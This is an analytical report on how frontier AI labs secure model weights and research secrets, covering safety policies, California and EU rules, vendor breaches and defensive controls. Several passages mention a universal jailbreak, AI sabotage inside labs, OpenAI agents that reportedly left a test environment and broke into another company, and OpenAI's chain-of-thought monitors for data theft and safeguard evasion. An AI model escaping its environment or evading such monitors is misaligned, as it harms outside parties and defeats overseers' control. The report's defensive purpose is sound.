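Google DeepMind's levels are easier to compare with other labs' because they refer to RAND's public scale. But like Anthropic's stricter measures, they are recommendations for the whole field. xAI's phrase "critical model information" could include some research secrets, depending on how the company reads it.

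A company that promises only to withstand non-state attackers has made no promise about the hackers behind the tampered Axios package, if the attribution to North Korea is right. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods but excluded those that singled out the company. It would probably have covered the Axios attack, but it would not have covered a state that broke into a vendor to reach Anthropic.

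### The 2025 exclusion of insiders

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before the company first had to meet it. Earlier versions excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard had to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they were state-compromised. These included anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal them.

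The policy's changelog gives Anthropic's reasons. The danger at that level was that many people would use a model without its safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought theft was less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. For the AI research threshold that applied then, Anthropic was worried about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stealing weights.

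The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but one thief can do more than it implies. If an insider posts the weights online, anyone can download a copy, and the developer's filters no longer apply to it. People obtained Meta's model this way in 2023.

Others objected to the timing. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, eight days after the change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so it could meet its own requirement. Anthropic's policy allowed revisions, and the company published the change and recorded it in the changelog. But if a company can revise a standard a week before it applies, the standard does little to constrain the company.

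The exclusion also matters for stolen logins. ASL-3 should stop an outside criminal even when he uses an employee's token. But his requests come from the employee's account, so the controls that would limit him are largely the ones that would limit a dishonest employee. A lab that has decided not to defend against its trusted staff has less reason to build those controls.

By 2026 Anthropic's recommendations had gone well beyond the old standard. Anthropic recommended that a developer whose models can automate AI research ensure that even malicious employees with maximum access could not cause a catastrophe. It added that a developer need not treat rivals as threats to its weights if they follow a credible industry-wide safety regime. Under such a regime, a lab might worry less about a competitor-owned coding tool such as Cursor.

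### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework, which has to describe the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

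The phrase most naturally means weights that the company has not published, so it would include the weights of a model that customers can use online but not download. Research secrets are not mentioned. The law requires a developer to describe its security practices but sets no minimum standard for them.

A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promise general, since a specific one is easier to break. Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from its legal compliance documents and does not intend the policy to cover every obligation.

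Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a lab would not have to report under this clause if a government copied a leading model's weights through a vendor and nobody was hurt.

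### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further on security. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

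A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it aims to stop, including outsiders not backed by a state and insiders. It must then take measures that meet the goal. For unreleased weights, the Code's list includes:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts if someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and during transfer
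- explicit authorisation for each person and piece of software with access.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The last item would apply to a coding agent that can open a weight file, but not to an assistant that can read only a researcher's mail. The Code's general rules on logins, software updates and malicious email might reduce the risk from such an assistant. The Code lists specific protections for weights but has no comparable list for training methods.

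The security commitment also does not cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A lab's older model can therefore lose this protection when a more capable open model is released, even if the methods used to train the older model are still secret and valuable.

Signatories of the Code must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days of learning about it. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires this report whether or not the breach causes an injury.

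### Whether the duties reach a vendor's breach

Neither SB 53 nor the Code puts duties on an ordinary software vendor merely because an AI lab uses its product. Both can apply to the lab after a break-in at a vendor, but only if the intruder gets far enough. The table applies the reporting rules to several possible outcomes.

| What a thief does after breaking into a vendor | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
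| Copies the lab's weights, and someone is injured as a result | Report within 15 days | Initial report within 5 days |
| Copies the weights, with no known injury | No report under the weights clause | Initial report within 5 days |
| Copies training code or research plans | No | Probably not |
| Uses an unreleased model through a staff account | Probably only after catastrophic harm | Probably only after a serious breach or harm |
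| Takes customers' contact details | No, though privacy law may apply | No, though privacy law may apply |

On this reading, the Hacktron team's access to OpenAI's main repository would not have triggered either weights rule, because the repository reportedly held no weights. The theft of credentials in the TanStack attack probably would not have triggered either rule. A thief could take the first two steps from a vendor towards the weights, and steal valuable research along the way, without these laws requiring the lab to tell anyone.

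Securities law may fill part of this gap. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule covers systems the company uses as well as those it owns, so it can apply to data held by a vendor. It has no special category for weights, and a stolen training method could qualify if losing it would seriously damage the business.

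Anthropic came under this kind of duty when it listed its shares in November 2026. Google, Microsoft and Meta were already listed. A listed company still decides what is material, though, and it can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed.

### Scores for the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Among other things, they checked whether each company had stated in advance which protections, including security, it would need once a model reached a given level of risk.

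The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve documents would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company quantified the risk it would accept or specified the model capabilities at which it would pause development.

A low score shows that a document is incomplete by these standards, but it is weak evidence about the lab's actual security, since a lab could have excellent defences and a vague policy, or the reverse. The overall score also covers matters such as board oversight, so a lab can raise it without promising anything more about its weights. The criteria concern risk management in general, so even a much higher score would not show that a lab had checked which apps its researchers had connected.

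The study's score for Anthropic applies to a policy that the company rewrote in February 2026, after the study appeared. The rewrite replaced lists of required controls with arguments that the company must make about safety.

### Secrecy and vague promises

Labs have a legitimate reason to withhold security details. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some passages to protect intellectual property and to avoid revealing too much about current defences to attackers. A thief could use a published list of connected vendors to choose which companies to break into. If the lab also described how it spots unusual downloads, the thief could more easily stay below the detection threshold.

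Critics reply that nobody can hold a company to a promise too vague to check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic commits to making a good argument for safety, but "They decide what is a good argument." He thinks the policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewritten policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

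A dispute over AI research shows how vague wording can hide relevant details. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an overall acceleration in progress "by less than a factor of 2", short of the doubling that would count towards its threshold. The evaluation organisation METR saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. The public statement was true, but it didn't show how close the figure was to the limit. Similarly, a lab could truthfully say that it "restricts" outside apps if it blocked only three of them.

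Much of what outsiders need to know would be of little use to an attacker. A lab could publish how many outside apps can read staff files, what share of those apps its security team reviewed in the past year, and whether hired testers who started with one employee's account reached the research environment. None of this would reveal the lab's settings or its vendors' names. If the testers succeeded, the lab could delay publishing that result until it had fixed the weakness, as researchers do when they report a flaw.

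Secrecy also protects a lab less well against a thief who has hijacked even one account. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, so if it keeps the document in an ordinary workspace, such a thief might be able to read it even though the public cannot.

Labs therefore have strong reasons to keep their settings, suppliers and detection methods secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold results. They have already shown that they can report failures safely. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of model tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. A similar public record of missed security measures would be more useful for judging the risk of theft.

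Some evidence suggests that security promises affect what labs do. Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company said this in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false claim could bring lawsuits. The article does not explain which protections were missing before the delay, or whether the delay had anything to do with outside tools.

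### Outside audits

An auditor can read material withheld from the public and publish a judgement. Anthropic's policy provides for this, but requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the omissions meet that test. The trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

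The November announcement does not clearly trigger this requirement, because Anthropic based it on future models and did not find that a current model had crossed the threshold. In a full review, reviewers will see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They will also judge whether the public redactions are justified, and they may publish criticism.

METR has already tried something similar. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it received a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's text, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. These terms evidently allowed public disagreement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had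 already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

That review did not cover security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on protecting model weights among its measures against misbehaving AI systems. A security review on METR's terms would need people who can test logins, networks and vendors, which takes different skills from evaluating a model.

Anthropic also plans a yearly outside check on whether it followed its policy's main procedures. This could confirm, for example, that the company published a report on time, but not that its defences work. The security certificates that AI companies show to business customers are similarly limited. An auditor checks that a company has suitable controls and follows them, usually for its commercial products, but does not certify that the weights are safe from theft by a state.

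Signatories to the EU Code must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. Officials can therefore routinely read any passages withheld from the public, but reading a framework does not involve inspecting the systems it describes. SB 53 lets a company redact its published framework to protect trade secrets and security, but the company must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

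Anthropic has also brought METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture inside the company as evaluators, with "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators, testing and auditing part of a US law. Embedding evaluators would let outsiders see how a lab works day to day instead of relying on what it publishes.

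Admitting outside evaluators also gives staff at more organisations accounts worth stealing. Unauthorised access to Mythos came through a contractor's worker, so a lab that admits evaluators has to protect their logins and devices as carefully as those of its own employees.

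## Which protections limited the damage

In August 2025 the attackers who had stolen Drift's tokens tried them against two security companies, Okta and Zscaler. They took customer data from Zscaler and got nothing from Okta, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

Such direct comparisons are rare. Companies seldom announce that a protection worked, and most claims about a protection come from incidents where it was missing. The table sorts the main protections by the public evidence for them, strongest first.

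| Protection | Step it should interrupt | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a vendor's token only from known addresses | From the vendor into the customer's accounts | Stopped stolen tokens at Okta |
| Secrets that nobody can read back | From one account into other systems | No sign that Vercel's intruder read them |
| Tokens bound to one device | From an infected laptop into accounts | Google reports less theft, without figures |
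| Separate corporate and research environments | From staff accounts to the research clusters | No reported crossing after the TanStack attack, and no reported attempt |
| Administrator approval and narrow scopes | From the vendor into the customer's accounts | Missing at Vercel |
| A waiting period for new package versions | From a tampered package onto a staff device | Missing on OpenAI's two infected devices |
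| Separate logins for outside-facing products | From an outside product into staff accounts | Missing at OpenAI's user forum |
| Approval by two people for access to weights | From the research environment to readable weights | No reported test in an attack |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the weights out | No reported test in an attack |

### Tokens that work only from known addresses

A company can set a service such as Salesforce to accept a vendor's token only from the network addresses the vendor normally uses. The service then refuses anyone who copies the token and tries it from elsewhere.

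Okta had set up such a limit for Drift. Its logs showed a short burst of attempts from outside the permitted range, all of which failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this limit the single most important control that prevented a breach. Okta benefits from this account, but it also found that the attempts matched the technical traces Mandiant had published.

Zscaler had already stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security. It planned to retire the token at the end of August, after making sure that nothing still depended on it, but the attackers used it first. Zscaler revoked the token as soon as Salesforce warned the company, but the thefts had ended a week earlier. The stolen data included customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, now recommends limiting the IP addresses from which tokens can be used and replacing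 tokens more often. Revoking the token on the day Zscaler stopped using Drift would also have prevented the theft.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls with protecting the company that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, a vendor of customer-management software. This is weaker evidence than the Drift case because Okta does not mention any attempt to use its own Gainsight token.

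Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, thinks the Drift attackers ran one automated script against every customer and did not persist when it failed. A more patient intruder who controlled the vendor's own servers could get around the limit by sending requests from an approved address.

Most of the burden falls on the security team. Bradbury says setting up the limits takes days or weeks of testing and help from every vendor. Okta's employees notice the matching rule for people, which lets them open Salesforce only through the company's private network.

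### Short-lived and device-bound tokens

Restricting access by IP address works better for a vendor's servers, whose addresses rarely change, than for employees who work from home and airports. For employees, a website can tie the login session to the device instead.

*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains how Google's version works. When someone signs in, Chrome creates a pair of cryptographic keys in the computer's security chip. The private key cannot leave the chip. The website issues only short-lived session cookies, and Chrome must prove it holds the private key before it gets a new one. A thief who copies a cookie can use it until it expires but cannot renew it.

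Google reports a "significant reduction in session theft" for sessions protected by Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) but gives no figures. It turned DBSC on by default for Google Workspace users of Chrome on Windows on 28 May 2026, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Okta examined a batch of stolen logins that August but did not test whether the session tokens still worked, so the batch cannot show how much DBSC helped.

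Employees hardly notice the protection, since the browser handles it in the background. Websites have to add support for it, though, and Okta says adoption is still at an early stage. Single sign-on is another gap, because as of April Google was still developing a way to tie a session at another company's site to the device on which the employee first logged in. Malware that stays on the laptop can still misuse a session from there.

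None of this would have protected Vercel, because the stolen token was on Context.ai's servers, not in an employee's browser. A similar method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties an OAuth token to the app that requested it. Bradbury says it could have prevented the Drift thefts. That is plausible only if the vendor stores its private key more securely than its tokens.

Short lifetimes are less useful on their own, since a thief who has also stolen the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens.

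### Secrets that nobody can read back

Vercel stored variables marked "sensitive" in an encrypted form that nobody could read afterwards. In April, the company said it had no evidence that the attacker had accessed those values, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel breach tied to Context AI hack* (2026). The attacker did decrypt variables that were not marked sensitive.

This comparison is useful but weaker than Okta's, because Okta saw attempts fail. Vercel saw only no sign of success, and the intruder may never have tried. Vercel has at least kept to its view, and in its bulletin, last updated in October, it still advises customers to replace only the unmarked values.

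For a lab, this protection would make it harder for an intruder to use one hijacked account to reach other systems. But a program must still receive the secret when it runs, so an intruder who can change the program may be able to get the secret too. The protection also doesn't cover passwords pasted into chat messages.

This protection is a minor inconvenience for developers, who cannot look up a value they need again and must find the original or issue a new one. Vercel made it the default for new variables after the breach.

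### Administrator approval and narrow scopes

Google and Microsoft let a company require an administrator's approval before an employee can connect a new app. Vercel had not required this approval, judging by Context.ai's April statement.

The research company Forrester argues in *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* that the attackers exploited "a definition gap", not a gap in procurement. Vercel had never bought anything from Context.ai, so Context.ai did not count as a vendor to check. An approval rule closes this gap because it applies to the connection, with or without a contract.

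Requiring approval for integrations gives much less protection when the vendor is widely trusted. Curry told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds or thousands of others. Such questionnaires record what a vendor says about its own security. Curry still did not know how the attackers had extracted the tokens.

Narrow OAuth scopes limit what a stolen token can open, even if the vendor's defences fail. The nearest public example is the Mixpanel breach, which did OpenAI little harm because Mixpanel had collected little data. That limit was on data collection rather than OAuth scope, but it works the same way.

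Both measures inconvenience employees. They have to wait for a decision on each new tool, and an assistant allowed to open only one folder cannot answer questions about anything else.

### A waiting period for new package versions

A waiting period stops a company's machines from installing a package version until it has been public for some time, usually a few days. This gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malicious code before it reaches the company.

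The two devices infected in the TanStack attack had not yet received this control, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The claim is credible because the malicious versions were brand new and the attack became public the same night.

Other incidents suggest that a short wait would often be enough:

- William Woodruff, a software engineer, examined ten supply-chain attacks. In eight of them the malicious version was available for less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026).
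- In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages with more than 2 billion downloads a week between them. They stayed up for about two hours, as GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* recounts.
- GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which a wait could have filtered out most of the malicious versions.

These reviews probably make the control look better than it is. They include only discovered attacks, and attacks that go unnoticed for months are less likely to be among them. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a package's own maintainer or a compromised build system.

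GitHub's Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing a package update. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had set a delay themselves in the feature's first ten months. Among the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. The study did not measure whether the delays prevented any attacks.

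Dependabot's waiting period applies only to the updates it proposes. An engineer who types an install command needs a similar setting in her package manager, and the infected Nx contributor's software was too old to support one. A rule for packages also would not have stopped the malicious version of Nx Console, because it was an editor extension.

Waiting delays new features and ordinary fixes by a few days. Dependabot's default wait does not apply to security updates, because a delay in fixing a security flaw could be dangerous.

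### Separate logins for outside-facing products

A break-in at OpenAI's user forum gave the Hacktron researchers tokens that also worked for employees' ChatGPT accounts. If the forum's tokens had worked only on the forum, the researchers would have had to find another way in.

Giving each outside product its own password would be the simplest way to separate the accounts, but it would put them outside the central sign-on system. Attackers often use stolen passwords on such accounts, so Okta requires its important vendors to support single sign-on. Many of these accounts belong to people who have partly left the company or to services that no longer have an owner, and they often lack a second factor. The thefts from Snowflake's customers relied on accounts that did not require a second factor.

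A lab can avoid both problems by keeping one central login and giving each product a token that every other product rejects. Staff may have to sign in more often, and some may need a second account for public forums. Nobody has reported an attack that this arrangement stopped, but the Hacktron case shows what can happen without it.

### Separation of the corporate and research environments

Separating the corporate and research environments should stop a thief who has access to an employee's email from reaching the training clusters. The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. OpenAI found no further intrusion after the TanStack malware infected two devices in its corporate environment, and Mistral AI reported no effect on its wider infrastructure. However, the malware gathered credentials automatically, and neither company describes anyone trying to reach the research environment, so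 the separation may not have been tested.

A lab's weights may also be on other companies' computers, so a thief could target the weakest of several environments, only one of which the lab runs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor login, logical separation, audit logs and protection against insiders.

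OpenAI unintentionally tested its own barriers in July 2026, when its agents left a test environment and broke into another company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) sets out a plan to harden the research infrastructure so that even if an intruder takes over a program or a whole cluster, there are few or no ways out.

OpenAI is shortening the list of outside addresses that research clusters can reach. High-risk programs get no direct or indirect internet access, except through a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a task needs them. Other research programs can use this service only case by case. Independent firewalls enforce these rules, and programs should not be able to change their own network limits.

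Untrusted code written by a model must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the code from the real one. Two separate layers of network controls surround the virtual machine. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that such code can reach.

OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments and look for weaknesses. It is also adding sensors, alarms for unusually large transfers, and decoys that reveal intruders who touch them.

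OpenAI lists all this under "changes made", but in August much of it was still under way. It was "narrowing or removing" outgoing access and "developing" a way to shut down risky tests across the company. The changes will make some work harder for researchers, since each experiment that needs live internet access now requires its own decision.

The plan would also make theft by an outsider harder, because a thief and a misbehaving agent both need a way out of the cluster. It gives much less detail about the corporate environment, where research secrets are kept in documents and email.

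### Approval by two people and limits on outgoing data

In May 2025, Anthropic described its two main controls on weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief with one hijacked account would need to steal or bypass the key and persuade the approver.

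No public report describes a thief trying this. The attack on Nx gives some indirect support, since the attacker published a product whose releases did not need a second person's approval. The attacker may have chosen that product for other reasons.

The control takes staff time, because someone has to be available whenever a colleague needs access. It also weakens if approvers stop reading the requests or managers allow exceptions. Anthropic listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so it evidently had some.

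Limits on outgoing data are meant to stop a thief who has got past every other protection. They cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying a large file takes long enough for the lab to notice. To make a 1-terabyte file take 30 days, a lab would have to limit the thief to about 0.39 megabytes per second (10^12 bytes ÷ 2,592,000 seconds). At that speed, the thief could still copy 5 gigabytes of training code in under four hours. Compressing the weights would also shorten the 30 days.

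In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on the speed of outbound data "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Anthropic also said that it had to work out how data left its systems to set the limits, and that this had improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders. That benefit does not depend on the limits. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, which would restrict researchers far more than limiting the speed of outbound data.

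### Whether to ban outside assistants

A lab could avoid many of these problems by forbidding staff to connect any outside assistant, because vendors would then have no tokens to lose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a narrower ban that covers only code assistants.

The Drift thefts are good evidence for a ban because reviewing vendors more carefully might not have helped. Hundreds of companies had chosen Drift, many had presumably vetted it, and Zscaler lost data through it even after the company had stopped using the product.

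The usual reply is that employees will then use assistants without permission, where the security team cannot see them. The Vercel breach lends this some support, because it began with a tool the company had never bought or reviewed. Verizon also found that most people using AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts.

Neither piece of evidence shows that a ban makes things worse. There is no mention of a Vercel ban on the tool in the published accounts, and Vercel's settings let the employee connect it. Verizon's figure is not a comparison between companies that ban assistants and companies that allow them. Some of those employees may have used personal accounts because their employer offered nothing else.

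The ban's effect also depends on how the lab enforces it. A rule in a staff handbook works only if everyone remembers and obeys it, whereas a Google or Microsoft setting can block the connection. A determined employee can still get around the block by pasting a document into a personal chatbot account. That may expose a valuable research plan, but the possible loss is smaller because the vendor does not get lasting access to her whole mailbox.

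The objection is stronger where the ban leaves staff with no good alternative. An engineer who cannot do her normal work has a strong reason to get around the rule, and the lab will probably grant exceptions. Leading labs make capable assistants themselves, so for them the evidence favours blocking outside connections by default and offering an internal tool. A small data supplier like Mercor has no model of its own and would find the same policy much harder to follow.

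### Tools that a lab runs itself

Using an in-house assistant removes the outside vendor, but the assistant may still have all the access that made the vendor dangerous. The Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's main code repository through an employee's Codex, which is OpenAI's own product.

The lab does gain a much better view of what the agent is doing. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents' actions and their chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitors look for behavior such as data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff who cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. A customer of an outside assistant would depend on the vendor for most of this.

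OpenAI has also tested some of the restrictions it places on Codex. In preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by more than 99% when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each tested run from the July incident.

These results concern agents that misbehave on their own. When a thief controls an employee's account, the agent treats the thief's requests as the authorised user's, and reading a code repository may look like ordinary work. Narrow permissions matter more in that case because they can prevent the agent from opening the repository and giving the thief its contents. Gekker and colleagues want such permissions to be detailed enough for a company to set and audit by policy.

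A lab can also buy a vendor's software and run it on its own computers. Context.ai sells its business product this way, including for networks with no outside connection, and says the March intrusion did not affect those customers. This keeps the lab's documents and tokens off the vendor's servers, but the lab still has to install the vendor's updates, and a thief who tampered with one could use it to get into the lab's computers. Waiting before installing each update would give the lab some time to learn of any tampering, provided that other customers installed the update first or somebody examined it.
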